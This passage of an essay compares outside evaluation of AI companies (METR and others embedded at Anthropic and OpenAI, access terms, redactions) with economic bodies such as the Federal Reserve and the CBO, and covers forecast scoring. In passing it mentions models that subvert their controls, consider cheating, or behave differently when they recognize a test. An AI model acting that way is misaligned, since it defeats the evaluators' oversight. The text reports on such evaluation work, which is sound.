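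Officials have also lost their posts over leaks. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Reserve Bank, resigned in 2017 after admitting he had played a part in leaking confidential FOMC information to an analyst. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally put its forecast online before the chancellor had delivered the budget, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week.

An AI company has more to lose than most banks from a careless visitor, since details of how it trains a model could be very valuable to a competitor. METR, the nonprofit testing group, keeps companies' secrets mainly through its own procedures. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and only the people working on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. In an August notice, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public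 models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

Companies have recently given some of their deepest access to nonprofits, although a public body should in principle find it easier to get sensitive material. CAISI's staff are federal employees, who commit a crime and lose their jobs if they reveal a company's trade secrets, whereas a nonprofit can offer only a contract and its reputation.

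### Levels of access to a model

The most limited form of access is the public interface, which anyone with an account can use under the company's terms of service. The company can end this access by closing the account, but nobody can take back a copy of an open-weight model that testers have already downloaded.

Government bodies usually get pre-release access. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that for o3 it had worked with the American and British institutes, METR and two other groups, and that assessors had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

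In August 2024, the US body now called CAISI signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic covering access to major new models before and after release. The British government has memoranda with several developers, but they are not legally binding. In either country, a company can decline to hand over its next model, as Anthropic has reportedly done with UK AISI.

Pre-release testing through an interface can also fail to establish how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress, partly because of a little extra evidence that Anthropic had shared.

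To test a model for dangerous abilities, evaluators often need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described giving the American and British bodies deeper access to test their safeguards, including access to versions with some protections removed. Only the developer can make such a version of a closed model, so the developer decides who gets one and for how long.

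Deeper access includes a model's internal reasoning and its training records. Recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and users generally see only a summary. The full text can show that a model noticed it was being tested, or considered cheating. Training records can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded that behavior. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

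That pilot also covered unreleased models that companies use internally and may never release. Pre-release testing misses these models until a launch is near. A California law now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't give the state access to the models.

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three public bodies with a legal right to demand more than companies offer. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documentation and other information about a general-purpose model. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. Since August 2026 a developer that refuses has risked a fine of up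 to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to the Federal Reserve's than to the CBO's. They are weaker for models that a developer uses only internally, because the Act mainly covers models put on the European market.

Outside evaluators get the deepest access when they work inside the company. Since October 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI have allowed versions of this, on quite different terms.

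### METR's six staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check the company's safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. The company reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. It was also working on narrower terms with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consultancy.

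EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) set out the main terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise, and set December 15 as the target for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

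Removing the veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. They saw only the internal version of one report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. It did not do so, and it made no redactions.

Redactions were far heavier in November, when METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted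 material and whether the findings depended on it. METR described Anthropic's right to redact in this case as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a set of predefined categories.

The access did reveal something the public would otherwise have missed. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a statement that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed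 the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for saying so.

Nobody else can check the calculation in full. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. The committee therefore had less access to evidence about Anthropic than six employees of METR, a Californian nonprofit. White conceded that withholding the information makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

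Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. The point about revocation is the strongest, because a company that can end the arrangement can prevent the next report altogether, while social ties might bias it.

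### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes the agreements that followed, which cover four organizations, each with its own project.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has the largest team whose size has been published. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. They are to check whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

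METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and a second project on monitoring is planned. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is to help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

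Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most complete terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts from training. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment.

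Transluce has editorial control over the published report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. It can report which requests OpenAI turned down and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version and can hear disputes.

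*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which add a restriction on interviews. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

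These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had missed Altman's pledge, but he welcomed the agreements as a voluntary first step. He was more doubtful about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thought its work looked a lot like contracting. That work may well be useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection.

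### Testing the arrangements for independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for comparing arrangements like these on power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers authority over the design of an evaluation and, separately, over the computers, data, money and models it depends on. Access means the terms on which evaluators can use those resources. Adequacy means whether the resources are good enough for the purpose. Independence is the ability to choose what to evaluate without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue evaluating from one model to the next, and be adversarial without risking future access.

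None of the arrangements with the companies meets that definition of independence:

| Arrangement | Who decides what to test | Limits on publication | Can the company end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with broad internal access | Anthropic decides what falls into the redaction categories | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, within material OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Yes |
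| UK AISI, closed models | UK AISI chooses the tests, the company chooses the models | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
| UK AISI, open-weight models | UK AISI | None from the developer | No |
| EU AI Office, under the AI Act | The Commission, under the Act's conditions | Legal protection of trade secrets | No |

Among the evaluators working by invitation, METR at Anthropic has the most adequate access. Its six people have broad access and can follow a lead from one document to another, as an auditor would. Transluce has six weeks and has to ask whenever a lead takes it beyond the agreed material. But deep access for one team does not let another reproduce its results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that other researchers may need a model's weights to reproduce a test, and that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of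 the software around it.

Adan and colleagues built the framework by studying twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence, partly because the researchers define dependence on a provider as a lack of independence. More surprisingly, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one of the joint tests, a 2025 test of AI agents, but there is no record that it ran any models. The paper gives the EU AI Office as an example of the reverse, since it ran tests that others had designed. An office with a legal right to inspect a model can make only limited use of it if it relies on someone else to work out what to look for.

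The CBO does well on the same test, even though it collects almost no data itself. Its staff decide how to estimate the cost of a bill, the law entitles them to agencies' material, and no agency can end the relationship because it disliked the last estimate. METR has seen more of Anthropic's secrets than the CBO usually sees of any department's, but it has no comparable right to see them again.

Governments could provide one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, and bills in Congress would go further.

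### The statistics that AI lacks

Even if evaluators had staff inside every AI company, they would still lack the consistent, independently collected statistics that economists take for granted. A CEA economist tracking unemployment does not have to negotiate with employers for data, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has asked households much the same questions for decades. It counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work, and either have looked for work in the past four weeks or are waiting to be recalled from a layoff. Critics can dispute that definition, but it is public, and this month's figure is comparable with last month's.

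AI has few public series of this kind. Since 2023, the Census Bureau has regularly asked a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI, which helps economists study its spread but doesn't help testers learn what it can do. Private groups track benchmark scores and estimate how much computing power goes into training. The companies hold the rest of the data, including how much of their research AI does, how often their safeguards fail, and how their internal models behave. Mowshowitz thought it an excellent sign when OpenAI released data in November on how well its models had predicted text over time. But OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish, and it can stop publishing such data.

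METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of model improvement has doubled shows the problem with this gap. METR needed special access and weeks of work to produce a number for one company in one month. Nobody can compare it with a figure for OpenAI or Google, because nobody has measured the same thing in the same way at those companies. The public will learn of another doubling at Anthropic only if the company gives someone access to measure it.

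A statistical agency could not get the data it needs about AI risk just by sending out questionnaires. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could check, and that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Economists in the 1930s similarly had to define national income before anyone could measure it. Some AI quantities are easier to measure. Computing power and spending already have units, and counting incidents requires only an agreed definition and a duty to report them. California already requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, which is due to begin publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027.

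## Checking the accuracy of the analysts' own work

When an economist forecasts next year's inflation, anyone can later measure the error against the figure a statistical agency publishes. Researchers have done this with decades of forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff, and the results look less favorable now than they did in the 1990s. AI evaluators' work can't be checked this way because no agency publishes the right answers.

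### Bias and efficiency

The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. If the staff forecast 2% inflation and it turns out to be 3%, the error is one percentage point. A forecaster is biased if the errors don't average zero over a long period. To measure accuracy, researchers usually square the errors and average them. In this mean squared error, one miss of two points weighs as much as four misses of one point.

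Efficiency is a stricter standard. A forecast is efficient if the forecaster could not have predicted its error from what they knew at the time. Suppose a forecaster is a point too optimistic in every boom and a point too gloomy in every recession. If booms and recessions are equally common, the forecasts are unbiased but inefficient, because anyone who knew the economy was booming could have improved them.

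Central bank forecasts are harder to assess because the people who read them can change the outcome. If Federal Reserve staff forecast 4% inflation and the FOMC raises interest rates in response, inflation may be 3% because the forecast was useful. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) showed that the staff's inflation forecasts have been biased for long periods, sometimes upward and sometimes downward, and argued that any assessment of them must account for this feedback.

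### The Federal Reserve's staff against private forecasters

Christina and David Romer, two economists at Berkeley, asked whether private forecasters would have done better if they had seen the staff's forecasts, which the Federal Reserve keeps confidential for about five years. An article they published in 2000 became the standard reference on the question. In the working paper behind it, Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with three commercial sources. Two were surveys of many forecasters, and the third was a forecasting company. For each source they estimated this equation:

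outcome − private forecast = *a* + *b* × (staff forecast − private forecast) + remaining error

Suppose *a* is zero, the private forecast is 3% and the staff forecast is 4%. If *b* is zero, the staff's disagreement has no predictive value and the private forecaster should stay at 3%. If *b* is 1, inflation will on average be 4%, and the private forecaster should adopt the staff's number.

Most estimates of *b* for inflation were close to 1 or higher. Against the Survey of Professional Forecasters, *b* was 0.59 for the current quarter, 1.10 for the next quarter and 1.73 for four quarters ahead. The result held when the Romers left out the early 1980s, when the staff had correctly predicted a sharp fall in inflation that private forecasters missed. It also held when they put the staff at a disadvantage by using the previous month's staff forecast. They thought the most likely explanation was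 that the staff were better at interpreting information, since the Federal Reserve put far more resources into forecasting than any company did.

The 2000 article used a more general equation, which gives each forecast its own weight:

outcome = *a* + *b* × staff forecast + *c* × private forecast + remaining error

The first equation is the special case in which *b* and *c* add up to 1. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, estimated the general version again with ten more years of data. These are their weights for inflation, with the share of the variation in inflation that the two forecasts together explain:

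| Forecasts made in | Horizon | Weight on staff | Weight on private | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1991 | Current quarter | 0.63 | 0.38 | 82% |
| 1974–1991 | Four quarters ahead | 1.57 | −0.53 | 65% |
| 1992–2001 | Current quarter | 0.71 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 1992–2001 | Four quarters ahead | 0.28 | 0.34 | 10% |

The staff remained better at estimating current-quarter inflation, where having many specialists helps. At four quarters, the horizon that matters more for interest rates, neither weight in the later period is statistically distinguishable from zero. The staff's growth forecasts did worse still. From 1992 to 2001, their mean squared error at four quarters was 29% larger than that of a forecast that assumed the economy would grow at its past average rate.

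D'Agostino and Whelan suggested that the staff's old advantage came partly from being insiders who, before the 1990s, had a better idea than outsiders of how much inflation the FOMC would tolerate. The committee began announcing its interest-rate decisions in 1994, and by then its commitment to low inflation was also clearer. *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (2025) attributes roughly a quarter of the difference in mean squared error between the Federal Reserve and private forecasters to monetary policy.

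The regression may exaggerate the decline, though. In the same paper, the staff's mean squared error for inflation four quarters ahead was 39% below that of private forecasters in the first period and still 36% below in the second. The regression has only 40 quarters of data and little movement in inflation to explain, which makes it hard to tell which forecast deserves the weight. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, also warned that these weights do not measure accuracy directly, because correlation between the two forecasts and bias in either can distort them.

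Longer samples confirm that the advantage faded. Hoesch and colleagues tracked it through 2015 and found that even the staff's short-range lead in forecasting inflation and growth weakened in the early 2000s. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts of consumer price inflation from 1980 to 2019 with the consensus of the Blue Chip survey. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the consensus. The staff were also more prone to large underestimates. In the worst 5% of cases they were too low by at least 2.17 points, compared with 1.60 for the consensus. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) also found the staff less accurate than the private consensus across 50 forecasts.

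This comparison is demanding because a consensus of around 50 forecasters cancels out many individual mistakes, whereas the staff produce only one forecast. Averaging the staff's forecast with the consensus reduced the mean squared error to 1.54, so the staff's forecast still helped.

### The committee against its own staff

In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Romer and Romer (2007) also checked whether FOMC members could improve on the forecasts that the staff gave them. The members published their own forecasts twice a year, after seeing the staff's and with about two weeks' more data. The Romers applied the two-weight equation to forecasts from 1979 to 2001, with the members in place of the private forecasters. The best weights for inflation were 1.10 on the staff and −0.10 on the committee, and for unemployment they were 0.97 and −0.03, so someone who had the staff's forecasts could have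 ignored the committee's.

For growth, by contrast, neither weight was statistically significant over the whole period, but from 1991 onward the committee's forecast had a weight of 1.74 and the staff's had a negative weight. Because the samples are small, the safest reading is that the members added nothing to the staff's forecasts of inflation and perhaps something to its forecasts of growth in the 1990s. Their disagreements with the staff may still have affected interest rates. When the members expected inflation to be one percentage point higher than the staff did, the committee tended to set rates about 0.3 points higher than its usual response to the staff's forecast would imply.

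### The CEA's forecast of 1993

Being more accurate than other forecasters is of little use if all the forecasts are wrong. When Laura Tyson became chair of the CEA in 1993, her staff had to supply the economic assumptions for President Clinton's plan to cut the budget deficit by $500 billion over five years. They assumed that potential output, the most the economy can produce without rising inflation, would grow by about 2.5% a year, and that unemployment could not fall much below 5.5% before inflation picked up.

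In her account for the Council of Economic Advisers, Tyson compares these assumptions with what happened later in the decade. Growth exceeded 3.8%, unemployment fell to 4%, and inflation was still only 2.6%. The growth comparison is imperfect because an economy recovering from a weak period can temporarily grow faster than its potential. But with unemployment that low and inflation under control, the estimate of 5.5% was plainly too high.

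After five years, an economy growing at 3.8% a year is about 6.5% larger than one growing at 2.5%, and it collects far more tax. Like the President's own advisers, the CBO, the independent office in Congress, had been too pessimistic. Between 1994 and 2000 the federal budget came out about $2.6 trillion better than the CBO had projected in 1993. The CBO later attributed about 38% of the improvement to the stronger economy and 25% to changes in policy.

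Tyson says Clinton still teases her about the forecasts. She says she tells him that they were unbiased and based on the consensus, and also that it is wise to err on the side of caution. These defenses are not quite consistent, because a forecaster who deliberately errs on the side of caution is biased. The first is more convincing. Her staff were competent and had no obvious motive to make the President's plan look worse, but they shared an assumption with nearly everyone who could have corrected them. The CEA would therefore have passed a check that compared its forecasts only with those of private forecasters.

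### Optimism in official budget forecasts

Governments more often err in the other direction. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments were too optimistic about both their budgets and economic growth, and more so the further ahead they looked:

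| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Errors in forecasting growth and the budget balance are connected. When growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance was typically worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP. The American and British governments' forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. That was roughly the size of their average deficits, which they repeatedly and wrongly forecast would disappear.

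A budget rule made the optimism worse. Euro members had promised to keep deficits below 3% of GDP, and Frankel found their forecasts more biased than those of other countries, especially in booms. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, until the 2010 crisis most euro governments over the limit predicted every year that they would soon be back under it. A finance minister can appear to meet a target by changing the forecast, which is much easier than raising taxes.

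Chile was Frankel's counterexample. Since the early 2000s, its government has taken key assumptions, such as the long-run price of copper, from panels of independent experts. Its official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms, and underestimated growth one year ahead by an average of 0.8 points. But Chile is only one country, and copper prices rose sharply in those years, which would have made almost any forecaster there look cautious.

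Fiscal councils such as Britain's OBR extend the Chilean idea from a few key assumptions to the whole forecast. In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues found that official budget forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in countries with a council, but called the evidence tentative. Governments that set up councils may already be more careful with money. Many European countries also created their councils after the debt crisis, along with other budget reforms and just before a recovery. Forecasts made at the start of a recovery tend to look less optimistic in hindsight, whoever wrote them.

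A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Frankel cites a 2000 study by Frendreis and Tatalovich, which found that the White House's budget office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the CBO and the Federal Reserve. All three were forecasting the same economy, so national habits can't explain the difference, though differences in skill might. Independence also doesn't prevent mistakes that have nothing to do with politics. For its first seven years, the OBR forecast a recovery in productivity growth that didn't happen, and it cut its forecast sharply in November 2017.

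### Reviews after a large miss

In March 2021 the Federal Reserve's staff expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to be 2.2% that year. They raised the forecast to 3.1% in July and 4.0% in October, but the actual figure was 4.6%. The staff went on underestimating inflation until late 2022. Gourio and Sarma, in *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, found that households, professional forecasters and FOMC members also made large errors from 2020 to 2024, on average about three times the size of their earlier ones.

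Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), three of the Board's own economists, reviewed the episode for the FOMC in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*. They reconstructed what the staff knew at each meeting and how they interpreted it. The staff had expected too much growth as well as too little inflation, which suggests that underestimating the recovery was not the main problem. They had expected shortages of parts and workers to pass soon, but the shortages lasted. The staff later brought in new data on shortages, adjusted their models and built additional ones. Insiders are well placed to write this kind of history, but they are also assessing their own department's work.

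In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing board asked an outsider, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, to examine how the Bank makes and uses forecasts. His review was published on 12 April 2024 with 12 recommendations, according to the Bank of England's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024). Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, as had those of other central banks. He was more critical of the Bank's main economic model, Compass. Central Banking's *Bernanke calls for total redesign of BoE forecasting* reported that he found "significant shortcomings" in the model and thought it might need replacing.

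Bernanke also wanted the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast, which it showed in a "fan chart" with shaded bands for uncertainty. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios so that readers could see what the Bank might do if its assumptions proved wrong. The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations on the day the review was published but said it would have to phase in the main reforms, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. Its Monetary Policy Report of May 2025 included two alternative scenarios. In November 2025 members of its rate-setting committee began explaining their votes individually in the published minutes, which also somewhat reduces the emphasis on the central forecast. New models and data systems take longer to build, and outsiders can't easily see how much progress the Bank has made on them.

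The review worked well because Bernanke understood the work, did not depend on the Bank for his career, and published his criticisms, so the Bank had to answer them. However, the Bank decided when to have a review and whom to ask, and could have chosen a less critical reviewer.

### Why AI tests are harder to mark

When testers report that a model solved 40% of a set of cyber tasks, they are describing the result of an experiment rather than making a prediction. Another team can check the figure by repeating the experiment. It is much harder to check the test's validity, meaning whether the tasks measure the ability people think they measure. For example, if testers give the model a software flaw and ask for a working attack, they don't test whether it can find the flaw, choose a victim or avoid detection. A model could do well on this test and still be of little use to a criminal, or do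 poorly and still be very useful for the untested steps.

Testers also can't check their warnings just by counting real attacks. If they warn that a model is dangerous, the developer strengthens its safeguards, and no attack follows, the warning may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. Central bankers have the same difficulty when they raise interest rates to prevent inflation, but they at least get a new inflation figure every month.

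The score also depends on the setup, meaning the instructions, tools, time and surrounding software that testers give the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score.

The standard setup is better for comparing models, because each gets the same treatment. The adapted setup shows what people can get out of this model if they put in the effort, which is what a government needs to know about a dangerous ability. An institute should preferably publish both scores, and if it publishes only one, it should say which setup produced it. Even a carefully chosen setup can give a misleading score, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test, as Rost pointed out.

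### What AI evaluators could be scored on

An AI institute could still make predictions that others can score. UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks is almost a prediction already. If the gap holds, an open-weight model should match today's best closed model on the same tasks within seven months. The institute could give that claim a probability and a date, and name the test and setup in advance.

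The usual way to mark such predictions is the Brier score. Write the probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one prediction is (*p* − outcome)², and the forecaster's overall score is the average. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three institutes each predict the same four events, and all but the third event happen:

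| Institute | Probabilities given | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.075 |
| Noncommittal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |

The overconfident institute got three out of four right and did no better than the one that did not commit itself. The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and the second doesn't depend on the forecaster. An institute that believes an event is 70% likely but announces 90% to sound decisive should expect to score 0.04 worse.

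Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. An institute that picks its own questions can pick easy ones, so someone else should choose at least some of them. The institute also needs to answer enough questions over enough years, because one surprise can make many predictions wrong at once.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd graded 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, missed by the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced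 mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

As in 1993, most forecasters were wrong in the same direction, so comparing them with their peers would have hidden the error. Todd found that company leaders, who have a financial interest in sounding optimistic, were only slightly too optimistic. That doesn't make them the best guides to the next 18 months, because people who always predict rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. The Federal Reserve's staff also once had a lead over private forecasters that seemed permanent but did not last.

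Institutes could also repeat each other's tests. The British and American bodies tested Kimi K3 together, which is useful but isn't an independent check if they share tasks and methods. In a replication, the second team would get the model and a description of the ability being tested, build its own setup, and publish its result before seeing the first team's. The two institutes could start now with open-weight models. Some disagreement would be due to chance. If each institute runs 200 separate tasks and the model solves somewhat under half, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. A larger gap would show how much the results depend on the testers' choices.

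Finally, someone could count the incidents that evaluators missed. After a serious attack or accident involving a model, a reviewer would check whether the institute had tested for the ability involved, what it found, and whom it told. Peneva and colleagues' meeting-by-meeting reconstruction is a good template. California's incident reports could supply some of the cases, although anonymized summaries won't be enough to match an incident to a particular test. The reviewer would also have to count false alarms, or an institute could get a perfect record by warning about every model. Warnings that led a developer to change something should be counted separately, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

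## Who decides what is published

Outsiders know that the Federal Reserve's staff once beat private forecasters, and that their lead faded, only because the Federal Reserve eventually published the staff's forecasts. Publication rules determine what outsiders can check and when. They also affect what staff are willing to write down.

### Four publication systems

| Body | What the public gets | Who approves it | What stays private |
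|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | An annual report, and other papers when the White House wants them | The White House | Advice to the President |
| Federal Reserve staff | Research papers signed by their authors | Research managers | Forecasts and policy options, for about five years |
| CBO | Cost estimates and budget projections | The CBO's director | Early estimates for bills that members are still drafting |
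| German Council of Economic Experts | An annual report and occasional special ones | The council's own members | Internal discussions |

The Employment Act requires the CEA to write an annual report, which the President must send to Congress with the Economic Report. The act gives the council no right to publish anything else. Its other studies are for the President, who can release or withhold them. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the CEA, because the council only advises and assists the President.

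Economists at the Federal Reserve publish under their own names, with a disclaimer that the views are theirs and not the institution's. Managers can comment on a paper before it goes out, but policymakers don't have to agree with it for it to be published. The main restrictions are that staff may not reveal confidential FOMC information and must avoid discussing monetary policy in public from the second Saturday before each meeting until the meeting is over.

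The FOMC releases its staff's forecasts after about five years, along with transcripts of its meetings, though no statute requires it to. In 1993, under pressure from Henry González, who chaired the House banking committee, the Federal Reserve disclosed that it had kept transcripts going back to the 1970s. Most FOMC members had not known this. The FOMC then agreed to publish the transcripts after a delay.

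*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) compared what members said before and after that change. Once less experienced members knew that the public would read their words, they came better prepared but took less part in the debate, even though publication was five years away. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain was larger than the loss.

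The CBO publishes more routinely than the other bodies. The 1974 act requires it, where practicable, to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Section 203 requires the director to let the public copy the CBO's data and estimates, except for national security information, trade secrets, personal records and material that a member of Congress has asked it to withhold. The CBO posts its formal estimates online, so a committee chair has little chance of hiding an unfavorable one. But members can get confidential estimates of a proposal they have not made public, and can rewrite it until the estimated cost is acceptable.

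The 1974 act does not expressly forbid the CBO from recommending policies, but Alice Rivlin, its first director, decided that it would not, and her successors have kept to her decision. This makes routine publication easier for Congress to tolerate, since the CBO estimates what a bill costs without telling members how to vote.

A 1963 German statute requires the Council of Economic Experts to deliver its annual report to the government by November 15. The government passes the report to parliament without delay, the council publishes it at the same time, and the government has eight weeks to respond. The council may describe undesirable developments and ways to avoid or correct them, but may not recommend particular economic or social measures. Members who disagree with the majority can put their own view in the report.

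In practice the German council makes recommendations fairly freely, despite the ban on them. In November 2022 it suggested temporarily raising taxes on people with high incomes to help pay for relief from energy prices. The finance minister, Christian Lindner, whose party had promised no tax increases, rejected the proposal but could not have kept it out of the report. The duty to publish has been much easier to enforce than the ban, because a missing report is obvious, while people can disagree about whether a paragraph describes an option or recommends it.

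### Two CEA chairs who disagreed about speaking out

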